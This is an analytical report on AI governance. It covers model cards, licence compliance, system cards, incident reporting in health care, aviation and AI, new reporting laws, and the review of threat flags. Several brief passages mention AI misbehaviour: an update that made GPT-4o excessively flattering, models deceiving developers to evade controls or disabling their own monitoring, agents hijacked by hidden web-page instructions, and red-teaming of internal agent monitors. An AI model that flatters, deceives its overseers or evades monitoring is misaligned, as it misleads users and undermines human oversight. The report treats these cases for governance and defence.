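The missing cards matter less than these figures suggest, because most belong to models that few people use. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for all but two of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) in January 2026.

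Many cards contain very little, though. The median card in the 2025 data had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Laufer and colleagues also traced which models were adapted from others. They found that cards tend to get shorter with each generation, and more of their text comes from templates or software. This is a problem because adapting a model can change its behaviour in ways the original card can't describe.

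Sections on a model's limits are missing most often. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 39 elements in the cards of 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They found nothing about out-of-scope uses for 99% of the models and nothing about bias, risks and limitations for 96%. For 23%, the output labels were ambiguous, so a user could not tell which label meant "positive".

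These percentages count models and not users. The 100 most popular models of this type had more than 99.99% of all downloads, so the other 400 in the sample had almost nobody to mislead. Popular models tend to have better cards:

| Models | Share with a card | Information on limits or safety |
|---|---|---|
| All 74,970 on Hugging Face, 2022 (Liang and colleagues) | 43% | 17% of the cards have a limitations section |
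| The 100 most-downloaded with cards, 2022 (Liang and colleagues) | All, by selection | 39% have a limitations section |
| 500 sentiment models, 2024 (Kadasi and colleagues) | Not reported | 4% cover bias, risks or limitations |
| 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | 99.6% | 75% have safety-specific fields |

Chae and colleagues relied largely on keywords to analyse the cards, so the 75% may include cards that contain the right words without being useful. They criticise disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" that don't describe the tests or the failures observed. Keywords can also pick out the wrong cards. When Gao and colleagues checked a sample of Hugging Face cards that their ethics keywords had flagged, 36% were irrelevant, often because they used words like "private" in an unrelated sense, as in "private discussion channel". They then read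 265 relevant documents closely and found that most only briefly outlined the risks, and that the few suggestions for reducing those risks were too vague to act on.

Test scores on model cards can also mislead. Kadasi and colleagues ran the sentiment models on three public datasets, and about 88% of those with a usable reported score performed worse than their cards indicated. They conclude that developers overstate performance, but this goes too far, because the cards rarely specified the test data and a model can score well on one dataset and badly on another. Even if the published score is accurate, a deployer who uses it as a forecast is likely to expect better performance than the model delivers.

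One reason for the omissions is that the people who write documentation often don't benefit from it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 publications with evidence on how people use them. Practitioners often felt that documentation counted for less in evaluations and promotions than work on the product. When rushed, some left questions blank or reused text that described a different system.

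Being candid about risks doesn't seem to make a model more popular either. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in a card. The number of keywords depended more on the developer, with many in the cards for Meta's and Google's models and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Two other studies found that more popular models had fuller documentation, but they covered a much wider range of popularity and measured documentation in general. Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between completeness and download rank. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. A likely explanation for the different results is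 that instructions for running a model attract users, while warnings about when not to run it bring the developer little benefit.

### Terms that do not reach the application

The licence is the easiest part of a card to follow downstream, because software projects have their own licences to compare it with. It also matters for safety, because some AI licences forbid certain uses, such as military ones, and require anyone who builds on the model to pass on the restrictions.

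Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often software projects that use a model keep to such terms. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python files that mentioned them. They then analysed the code to confirm that each program ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 projects. They compared each project's licence with that of the model it used. Of the 362,424 links they could classify, 128,568, or 35.5%, broke the model's terms under the study's rules.

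The rate depends heavily on those rules. The compatibility table behind the European Commission's licensing tool gives 3.2% for the same stage, and one from an earlier academic study gives 1.1%. Most of the difference probably comes from cases where a project with a permissive licence (one that allows almost any use) runs a model with an AI-specific licence. These cases account for 109,214 of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues argue, fairly, that the older tables miss the special conditions in AI licences. But they also say that compatibility is often a matter of legal interpretation, and a program that only downloads a model when it runs may not count as redistributing it. The 35.5% is therefore weak evidence of lawbreaking, but better evidence that the next developer, who sees only the project's licence, may not know that the model came with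 restrictions.

People often fail to meet even the simple terms of permissive licences, which mostly ask them to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. A follow-up paper, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 95.8% of models labelled with such a licence did not include its text. When a model did include both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had complete licence documents of their own, so their developers evidently knew how to include them. The notice may get left out because a programmer can load a model with one line of code, without opening the files that came with it.

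Some usage restrictions do not appear in the model card. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the models' cards or licences. Only 21.2% of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy mentioned in their documentation.

None of these audits traced safety warnings in the same way. Software can track a licence more easily than a warning written in ordinary prose, and copyright law does not require anyone to repeat a warning, so warnings may well be passed on less often than licences.

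### Whether deployers read the cards

Nobody seems to have measured what share of deployers open a model's card before adopting it, or how often a card changes their minds. Winecoff and Bogen say there is limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. The claim that cards go unread is a plausible guess based mostly on interviews and small experiments.

The interviews suggest that people skim documentation. According to Winecoff and Bogen, many AI practitioners look at it only briefly before seeking answers in meetings, and user interface designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. This can work well inside one company, where the card is a starting point for a conversation, but it works badly when the model comes from another organisation and there is nobody to ask, as is usual with downloaded models.

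Experiments with documentation often begin by showing it to people. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), for example, researchers held hour-long interviews in which they directed participants to an ordinary model card and then demonstrated an interactive one. Such a study can help find a format that people understand, but it can't show whether they would have opened the card on a busy day.

Reading may not be enough either. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen cite, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, though those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. The documentation helped practitioners reach the fourth step of the chain, understanding, but both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans.

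The best evidence that cards affect behaviour comes from an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them, averaging about 600 words and taking 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, and compared downloads over the three weeks before and after. As a control group they used 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. To keep the most popular models from dominating, they divided each model's weekly downloads by its earlier average. The estimated effect is a difference between two differences:

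$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{new card}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. In the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the estimated effect was about zero.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the control group had the same holiday. The successful batch had only 16 models, so chance or a few unusual models could explain much of the difference between the batches. The experiment gives some reason to think that a good card attracts users, but Liang and colleagues call for larger trials.

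An increase in downloads would not show that a model card made anyone safer. Wu and colleagues note that download counts include automated downloads by software, in which nobody reads the card's warnings. A person may also download a model because its new card has a helpful code example, and skip the section on limits. An effective warning should sometimes reduce downloads, because people for whom the model is unsuitable will choose another one. Researchers would need to know what each person planned to do with the model to detect this effect.

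### System cards from large laboratories

The big laboratories publish longer documents, called *system cards*, with major releases. Some of the contents are useful to deployers. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A security company would want to know this before switching models.

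Other features make model cards hard to use. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This avoids repetition, but a reader who wants the full picture needs all three documents. Comparing laboratories is harder still. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that laboratories often test different things, and may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark.

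Many developers publish no safety results for a model, or publish them after people have started using it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, 31 of the models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The count also weights minor and flagship releases equally, so it probably overstates how many users lack this information.

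The broadest measure of disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models and business. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. Its team revised the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to gather the information on six companies itself, whereas in 2024 all the companies had submitted reports.

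Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A more serious gap for deployers is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score better than it will perform in use. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so companies could evidently publish most of the missing information.

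Disclosure is especially poor for *agents*, products that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as browsing the web or editing files. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Companies described what their agents can do much more fully than how they tested them. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields, or 56%. Across all 1,350 fields, 227 were blank, which implies that only about 8% of the fields on other subjects were empty.

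Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The index's website lists no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A deployer can't learn from such a model's system card, however good, how the model behaves once another company has connected it to email and a payment system.

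Laboratories publish system cards only when they release something. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if they report their internal use of models only in these cards, uses unconnected with a particular release may go unreported. It suggests a separate report at regular intervals, such as every three months. Deployers may also not see everything that companies disclose. According to the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure.

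### Getting a card to change a decision

One remedy is to make more of the card readable by software. Hugging Face cards can already begin with a block of structured data for facts such as the licence. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that also records the earlier models a model descends from, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and the results of safety tests, in a form that programs can compare. A prototype by Jewitt, Li and colleagues detects licence conflicts and suggests alternatives. It found at least one compliant licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, but it relies on the licence tags that developers enter, so a wrong tag produces a wrong answer.

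Software is good at recording facts it can measure. In 2022, automatic training tools had written about 85% of the environmental-impact sections on Hugging Face. Software is much worse at recording why a developer made a choice, or which uses the developer considered and rejected. Winecoff and Bogen warn that these parts, which people write by hand, are often crucial for judging possible harm and also the most likely to go out of date. A 2023 study, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that Hugging Face's cards lacked essential categories for a model's version, which makes an outdated card harder to spot.

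A company can also block deployment until a model has an acceptable card. None of the studies above tested this. It should work well for clear-cut problems, such as a licence that forbids commercial use or a card for the wrong version. If the check only requires some text under "limitations", employees will probably write filler, because rushed employees already reuse text about other systems. A more useful check would require the deployer to enter the planned use and would stop the launch if the card does not list it. Someone would then have to decide whether the difference matters.

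That points to a third remedy, a named person at the deployer who must read the card and sign for it. Someone can easily sign without reading, but a short note listing which limits apply to the planned use, and which test or safeguard the company has added for each, is harder to fake because a colleague can check whether the test took place. The signer needs enough time to read the card and the authority to refuse a launch. This would be expensive for a small firm that uses dozens of models, so it makes most sense for uses that could seriously hurt someone.

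Deployers can also demand better cards before they buy. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically prioritise documentation only when regulations or clients require it. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. This is consistent with customers being able to get information by asking for it, although these companies also differ from consumer-focused ones in other ways.

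A large company could test fairly cheaply whether model cards affect decisions. It could ask several teams to choose a model for a realistic task, and give half of them a card disclosing a limitation that makes the obvious choice unsuitable. The other half would get the same card without that limitation. If both groups chose that model equally often and planned the same tests, the warning would have had no effect, however well written it was.

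## Incident reports that do not lead to change

A model card can describe only the problems found before release. An *incident report*, which records harm or an event that nearly caused it, should bring later problems to someone who can learn from them. This works only if someone notices the event and reports it, a recipient picks the report out from the rest, an analyst finds the causes, and somebody changes something. The reporter also needs to hear back, or they may not report the next incident.

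In the autumn of 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early because its crew had misunderstood air traffic control. It narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. The United States then built a system for sharing such warnings. Hospitals later tried to copy it, with mixed results, and governments are now setting up reporting systems for AI.

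### Where reports get lost in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) set up a national reporting system in 2003, and there is now considerable evidence on what happens to the reports.

Many incidents are never reported. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the English NHS. In one, a survey of 267 staff at five hospitals, a third had never reported an incident, and only 23% were confident that they knew how the process worked. Some may have had nothing to report, but staff in other studies said that they lacked time, feared blame or expected nothing to come of reporting. Reporting is far less common among family doctors. In the first three months of 2026, only 9.2% of general practices recorded even one incident, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event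 Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). AI companies also have to decide what to report. OpenAI decided not to tell the police when it banned a user's account, and months later that user carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

A reporting system can receive more reports than people can review closely. The English system received 829,300 records in those three months, and 94% of the incidents graded for physical harm had caused little or no harm. A national team of clinicians looks for new risks in records of the more serious incidents. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* puts the team's workload at about 32,000 records a year, though this figure seems to date from before the current system fully replaced the old one in 2024. That would be about 1% of the records received annually at the 2026 rate.

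The team selects mostly by severity, and incidents causing death or severe harm would alone now number about 31,000 a year. It also reads every report from a patient or member of the public, and when one case suggests a wider problem, it searches for similar events, including near misses. An unusual event that hurt nobody and resembles no serious case is therefore easy to overlook. Hospitals also review their own reports, so far more than 1% get some attention. But in the interview study *Acting between guidelines and reality*, health-care managers left reports of "minor" incidents unattended because there were too many for the time they had, and they generally regarded this as a failure.

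*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that health care misunderstood the reporting system it copied from aviation. Aviation reports are brief and often inaccurate, but they trigger investigations, which are the useful part. Health care copied the forms and databases without the investigators, and then tried to increase the number of reports. Macrae sums up the result as "we collect too much and do too little". Patient falls, for example, made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the English system. Hospitals could count common falls another way and keep incident reports for serious or surprising events.

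Macrae also warns against using the number of reports to measure safety. If reports of a problem decline, the hospital may have fixed it, or staff may have got used to it. If the same kind of report keeps arriving, staff are reporting the problem well but the organisation is failing to learn from it.

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 primary care reports, objected to part of this. It agreed that collecting more reports for their own sake is no remedy, but defended analysing large sets of them as a way to learn. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Reading thousands of reports together can show that the same mistake happens in many places, which nobody in a single hospital could see, but somebody still has to visit some of those places to find out why.

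Few incident reports lead to a full investigation. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) cites unpublished estimates suggesting that NHS trusts, which run hospitals and similar services, carry out up to 3,000 safety investigations and about 15,000 other "learning responses" a year. That is at most one investigation for every 1,100 records at the 2026 rate. The ratio is not alarming in itself, since most incidents don't deserve a full investigation, but it makes choosing which ones to investigate very important.

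Investigations may also produce recommendations that change little. The same review counted more than 450 recommendations from inquiries into maternity care over five years. Across the NHS, it found that the overwhelming majority of recommendations came without data on cost or expected effect, and that their number confused staff and moved clinicians into jobs checking whether other clinicians had complied.

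In the five-hospital survey, 33% of those who had reported an incident felt that the main problem had been resolved, and 60% had noticed similar incidents since. These are impressions from a small sample, and an incident can recur even after a change has made it rarer. There is also some evidence of benefit, as NHS England cites an estimate that its national review work saves 160 lives and £13.5 million in treatment costs every year. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the NHS's own safety strategy and nobody can observe a prevented death.

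Only 28% of the reporters in that survey had received any feedback. The larger and more recent 2025 NHS staff survey asked more narrowly whether staff get feedback about changes made in response to reports, and 39% did not agree that they do, according to the organisation Patient Safety Learning. A lack of feedback discourages further reporting. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a 2025 study, 52 health-care workers described shortcomings in how their organisations handled reports. Their most common complaint was that reports rarely led to concrete change, followed by problems with sharing the lessons and a lack of feedback.

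The NHS has tried more than once to fix this. A 2015 framework was meant to concentrate effort on the most serious incidents, and under a 2022 framework, responses should be in proportion to what can be learned. Louch and colleagues observe that each earlier policy drew similar criticisms.

### What aviation does differently

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of the 1974 crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, so pilots can admit mistakes without writing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since April 1976.

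Its admirers usually credit four features:

- **Confidentiality.** A safety analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter and keeps the details of the event.
- **Limited immunity.** The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it promptly and meets certain other conditions.
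- **Expert analysts.** Specialists from each branch of aviation screen every report, so a reporter does not have to explain the basics or choose the right category.
- **Published lessons.** NASA sends alerts to organisations with the authority to act, and puts selected reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

The immunity gives people a personal reason to report, which a hospital nurse who expects blame does not have. Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026, the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250.

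Even this system has lacked the resources to process every report fully. Some years ago, InvestigateWest, a news organisation, reported that about ten part-time experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them. Full processing included contacting the reporter and writing a summary for the database. The programme's director said its funding had been flat since 1997. Having ten experts read everything quickly and then fully process a minority may still be better than having them try to treat every report the same way.

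It is hard to say how much safer ASRS has made flying, partly because aircraft, training and navigation improved over the same fifty years. NASA credits it with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity by crews during critical phases of flight, but also writes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Macrae writes that aviation had decades of experience with formal accident investigation before it began collecting incident reports. Another industry that copied only the reporting system should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

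The midair collision over Washington on 29 January 2025 showed that ASRS reports, too, can fail to lead to change. An army helicopter hit an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport, and 67 people died. The Associated Press's *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* found scores of ASRS reports over two decades about near misses and congested skies around the capital, many of them about military helicopters. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) testified that several reporting systems contained earlier accounts of close calls there, some involving the approach to the same runway. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA.

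The FAA also had data. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came close near the airport. In 85 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

People had drawn the right conclusion before the crash, so the evidence of warnings does not rest only on reports picked out of a database of millions in hindsight. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic controllers and from helicopter operators who had raised concerns about known conflict areas. FAA rules also required an annual review of helicopter route charts, but the agency could not show that this had been done for Washington. NASA can alert the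 FAA to hazards reported through ASRS but cannot change helicopter routes itself. The FAA told ABC News that ASRS reports are one of many sources it uses to identify risks.

### AI databases built from news stories

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents work differently from ASRS. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and covers alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning reputable news media. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard".

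Both databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but much less useful for learning why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that such databases rely mostly on public information, which leaves out the records an investigator would need. Suppose an AI agent emails a customer list to a stranger. A newspaper can report that it happened, but finding the cause requires the agent's activity log, documentation of the system and its instructions, and details of the tools it could use. The agent may have read a web page with hidden instructions, misunderstood its user or had access to files it didn't need, and each of these needs a different fix.

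Sometimes even the developer struggles to find the cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. An outsider with only screenshots of the flattery would have had little chance of working that out.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find gaps throughout the process. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying incidents by cause or by harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection, so it is hard to say whether a given cause is becoming more common. Proposed report forms also differ in how much they ask about causes, because there is no agreement on whether a report should explain an incident or only flag it for investigation. Macrae would have reports only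 flag incidents, since the reporter often doesn't know the explanation yet. But flagging works only if someone then investigates, and Sidhu and colleagues describe AI incident analysis as still in its infancy.

AI also lacks a widely adopted system for reporting near misses. Companies monitor their products automatically, but this fails to catch many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company may not notice small harms to many people unless those people complain.

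### A million reports that nobody could follow up

The clearest example of a reporting system overwhelmed by AI-related reports comes from child protection. Technology companies in the United States report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC passes reports to law enforcement. It began tracking reports connected with generative AI in 2023, and NCMEC gives these totals:

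| Year | Reports connected with generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services |

The Amazon reports contained no actionable information. They came from scans of data that Amazon had gathered to train AI models, and they did not identify an offender or a victim. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) that without more detail NCMEC could not trace the material and work to get it removed. Amazon replied that it did not have the information needed for an actionable report because of how it had sourced the data. Amazon had no legal duty to include that detail.

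NCMEC later told Senator Charles Grassley that none of Amazon's AI reports in 2025 were actionable when law enforcement received them, according to The Washington Times (2026). NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* states that the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds that year. Amazon's AI reports therefore made up about 5% of the total but nearly three quarters of those connected with AI. It is unclear how much staff time they took, because software can quickly set aside a million similar reports once somebody has recognised the pattern.

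The reports misled the public about the size of the problem. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) traces the confusion to a single checkbox on the CyberTipline form. A company could tick it for old photographs found in training data, for new images a user had generated, or for a user's typed request for such images. Without further details, these reports looked the same, and for months people misread the total as a measure of AI-generated abuse. Excluding Amazon's reports, the number of AI-connected reports rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2025, not 22-fold. A better form would have made it easy to find the more than 182,000 reports that NCMEC counts about offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

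Amazon (2026) says it has since reduced false positives and will include actionable information where available. That should help, but the form also needs to change, as Stanford CIS argues, because the next company to scan its training data will have to use the same checkbox.

### What the new laws require

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require certain AI companies to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, including many products that the American laws do not cover.

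| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
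| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
| What the recipient must do | Review developers' reports and publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027 | Publish an annual report | Take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the European Commission |
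| Staff the law requires | No set number | No set number | "Adequate" resources, with no set number |

The definitions and most of the deadlines here follow Sidhu and colleagues. The definitions have some odd results. California does not count the theft of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. If a hiring tool illegally rejects women, that is a serious incident in the EU but not in California. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring but has done no damage yet, this may be reportable in California but not under Article 73. California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because laboratories would otherwise have a reason to test less.

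The difference between 72 hours and 15 days probably matters less than what happens after the report. Macrae quotes a saying from aviation safety that early reports are often inaccurate and usually entirely wrong. A fast report can still help others protect themselves, provided nobody treats it as final. The European Commission's form allows for this, since providers first give the likely cause and leave the definitive one to a later report. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident and take corrective action. Of the three laws, this one links reports to change most strongly, but it leaves the company to investigate itself. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which can take over the investigation of a serious accident from the people responsible for it.

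California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports developers send, but SB 53 does not require it to find causes or order changes. According to the office's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can submit incidents confidentially through a portal. The page gives no number of analysts, method for sorting reports or results. SB 53 does not require a summary until January 2027, when New York's duty also begins, so neither state has yet had to show what its reports achieve. Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not oblige authorities to publish the reports they receive.

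### Broad or narrow reporting

A narrow rule like the EU's would not have covered the first flight at Dulles, because nobody was hurt. Cases like this are the main argument for collecting near misses. A second argument is that some harms look trivial individually and are serious only in aggregate, such as small errors by a chatbot that millions of people ask about their health. Sidhu and colleagues cite the researchers Dixon and Frase, who want companies to report all AI incidents and near misses regardless of severity.

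The argument for narrow reporting is that the people who read the reports have limited time. Suppose an office can examine 500 reports a year. Under a narrow rule it receives 1,000, of which 20% contain something worth knowing. Under a broad rule it receives 100,000, of which 1% do. The broad rule brings in 1,000 useful reports instead of 200, but if the office picks at random, it will read only about 5 of them a year, compared with about 100 under the narrow rule. To find as many under the broad rule, it would have to sort the reports well enough that 20% of those it examines are useful.

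These numbers are invented, but they show why the answer depends on how well reports are sorted. Sorting by severity is easiest, but it discards the near misses that justified the broad rule. ASRS has experts read every report, which is feasible at 10,000 a month but would be much harder at the English health service's quarter of a million. AI could do much of the first reading, and NHS England plans to use machine learning to analyse its records. Better sorting would not have made Amazon's reports useful, because it cannot recover information that the sender left out.

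Macrae proposes asking for reports of specific kinds of events, revising the list as understanding improves, and keeping a catch-all category for surprises. For AI, the list might include a model that disables its own monitoring, or a safety filter that stops working across a whole product. It would cover far fewer events than "anything that could have caused harm", and companies could tell more easily whether they had complied. Lessons can spread quickly when near misses are disclosed. One AI laboratory's disclosure has already prompted another to search its own records.

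A sensible system would probably have two reporting channels. Companies would have to report serious harm and a short list of precursors, and keep the relevant logs so that someone independent could investigate. Employees and users could report anything else voluntarily and confidentially, to a body that does not punish them. The second channel should start small, because if the body ignores early reports, it will have trouble attracting more.

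Neither channel would have fixed the problem at Reagan National Airport, where the reports were good but the regulator did not act on them. A partial remedy is to require the organisation that can fix a problem to answer each alert by a deadline, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing, and to publish the answers with security-sensitive details removed. Macrae describes something similar inside airlines, where managers must account for the improvements they made after an investigation. A regulator could still give a poor answer, but controllers and pilots could at least see it and object before an accident.

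## Warnings that reach a person but not a decision

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong, but AI companies also produce warnings before any harm occurs, when software flags a worrying conversation or a tester dislikes a new model. Unlike the incident reports the new laws require, these warnings mostly stay inside the company. Their effect depends on *escalation*, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it, and on what that person decides.

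### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users who may be planning violence. Automated systems use classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists and other tools to scan what people write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or ask for a more detailed review. OpenAI aims to ban serious offenders immediately.

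Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police, who then have to decide what to do.

The software, the reviewer and the investigators must therefore each escalate a real threat before anyone outside the company hears of it. The threat must also occur somewhere the company monitors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI had left some of its training runs unmonitored.

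### Ten thousand alerts for 95 threats

Dangerous conversations are very rare, so even an accurate detector mostly produces false alarms. Suppose that the user is planning violence in 100 out of 10 million chatbot conversations, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
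| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |

The chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.94\%$$

At five minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts, to find the 95 real threats. Five minutes is also short for a case where the worrying pattern develops over several days. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so a company that judges reviewers by overall accuracy could easily miss that they had stopped reading.

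Suppose the company has only 100 hours of reviewers' time. They can read 1,200 alerts, and if they pick at random, about 11 will be real. A less sensitive detector might do better. If it caught 80% of the dangerous conversations but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the harmless ones, it would produce about 1,080 alerts. The reviewers could read them all in 90 hours and would see 80 real threats. A developer who tested only the software would probably have preferred the first detector, because it misses fewer threats.

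This trade is not always available, since a stricter setting may miss many more threats than that. Most detectors can also score each conversation. If reviewers started with the highest scores, they would find more than 11 threats with the first detector. But the company still has to choose a setting that suits the staff it has, and test the software and the reviewers together.

### Ignoring the machine and trusting it too much

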